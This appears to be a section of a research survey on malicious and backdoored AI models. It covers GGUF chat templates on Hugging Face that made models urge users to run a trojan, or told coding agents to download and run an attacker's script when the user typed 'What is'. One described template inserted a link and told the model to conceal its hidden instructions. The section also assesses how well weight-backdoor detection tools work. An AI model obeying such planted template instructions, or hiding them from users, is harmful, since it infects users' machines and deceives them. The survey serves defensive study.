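- Mir2k published two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, where the software that runs the model never looks. On 26 November, the account changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command.
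- timdedid published three models aimed at coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that whenever the user typed "What is", the template told the agent to download and run a script.

The timdedid models have a trigger, "What is", and a target behaviour, running the attacker's script, so a user would experience this as a backdoor. But the behaviour comes from instructions in the template, not from anything the model learned, so anyone who opens the template can read them, and replacing it removes the behaviour. The trigger is so common that the attacker evidently cared more about infecting many people than about staying hidden.

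KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one malicious file, with a matching hash, was still available from Ollama, another distributor, and had 173 downloads.

Another survey, *Canary*, examined the templates of 185,000 GGUF models and found 24 dangerous ones. Of these, 20 tried to run code and four changed the model's answers under certain conditions. The clearest of the four made the model insert a link and told it not to mention the hidden instructions. However, that model's name begins with "test", so it may have been an experiment. Security researchers also upload malicious files to test scanners, so the malicious files on a site should not all be counted as attacks. One repository, *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc*, is openly labelled as a deliberately malicious example for a programme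 that collects such flaws.

### No confirmed backdoor in weights

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a real attacker has planted a triggered backdoor in the weights of a public model or adapter, including by poisoning a dataset. This is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, because hardly anyone can find them.

Hugging Face is the only major model repository with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). It checks uploads for known malware and for files that could run code, but these checks don't test how a model behaves. Düzgün's and *Canary*'s surveys covered far more models than any experiment, but they looked for suspicious files and templates, so they could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

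Tools that examine weights are not ready for such a survey. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one on 22 models and adapters. It identified four of the five with backdoors, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". On a public repository, it would leave nearly every model for a person to check. It also did this well only on examples its designers had used to refine it. *LoRAScan* (2026) evaluates a method for detecting prompts that trigger a backdoor in an adapter, but its 75 test adapters came from a research benchmark, not from public uploads. TrojAI's detectors also performed poorly on the subtler backdoors in language models.

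A victim might not recognise an attack either. If a coding model inserts a security flaw when it sees a certain company's name, the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake. If there were 100 backdoored models and investigators had a 1% chance of finding and reporting each one, the chance of no reports would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

One reason to think backdoored weights really are rare is that attackers who want passwords or cryptocurrency can get them with a fake repository or an altered template, which takes far less skill than training a backdoor. This argument is weaker for a government or competitor that wants to stay hidden for years, and such an attacker would also be the least likely to appear in these reports.

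None of these incidents involved a reinforcement learning agent or a graph neural network. People have beaten publicly available Go programs by exploiting their weaknesses, but nobody planted those weaknesses. The closest case to an attack on a deployed agent is timdedid's targeting of coding agents, which were language models following instructions in a template. A bank that uses a graph network to detect fraud has little reason to publish it, so outside researchers couldn't scan it for backdoors even with a reliable method.
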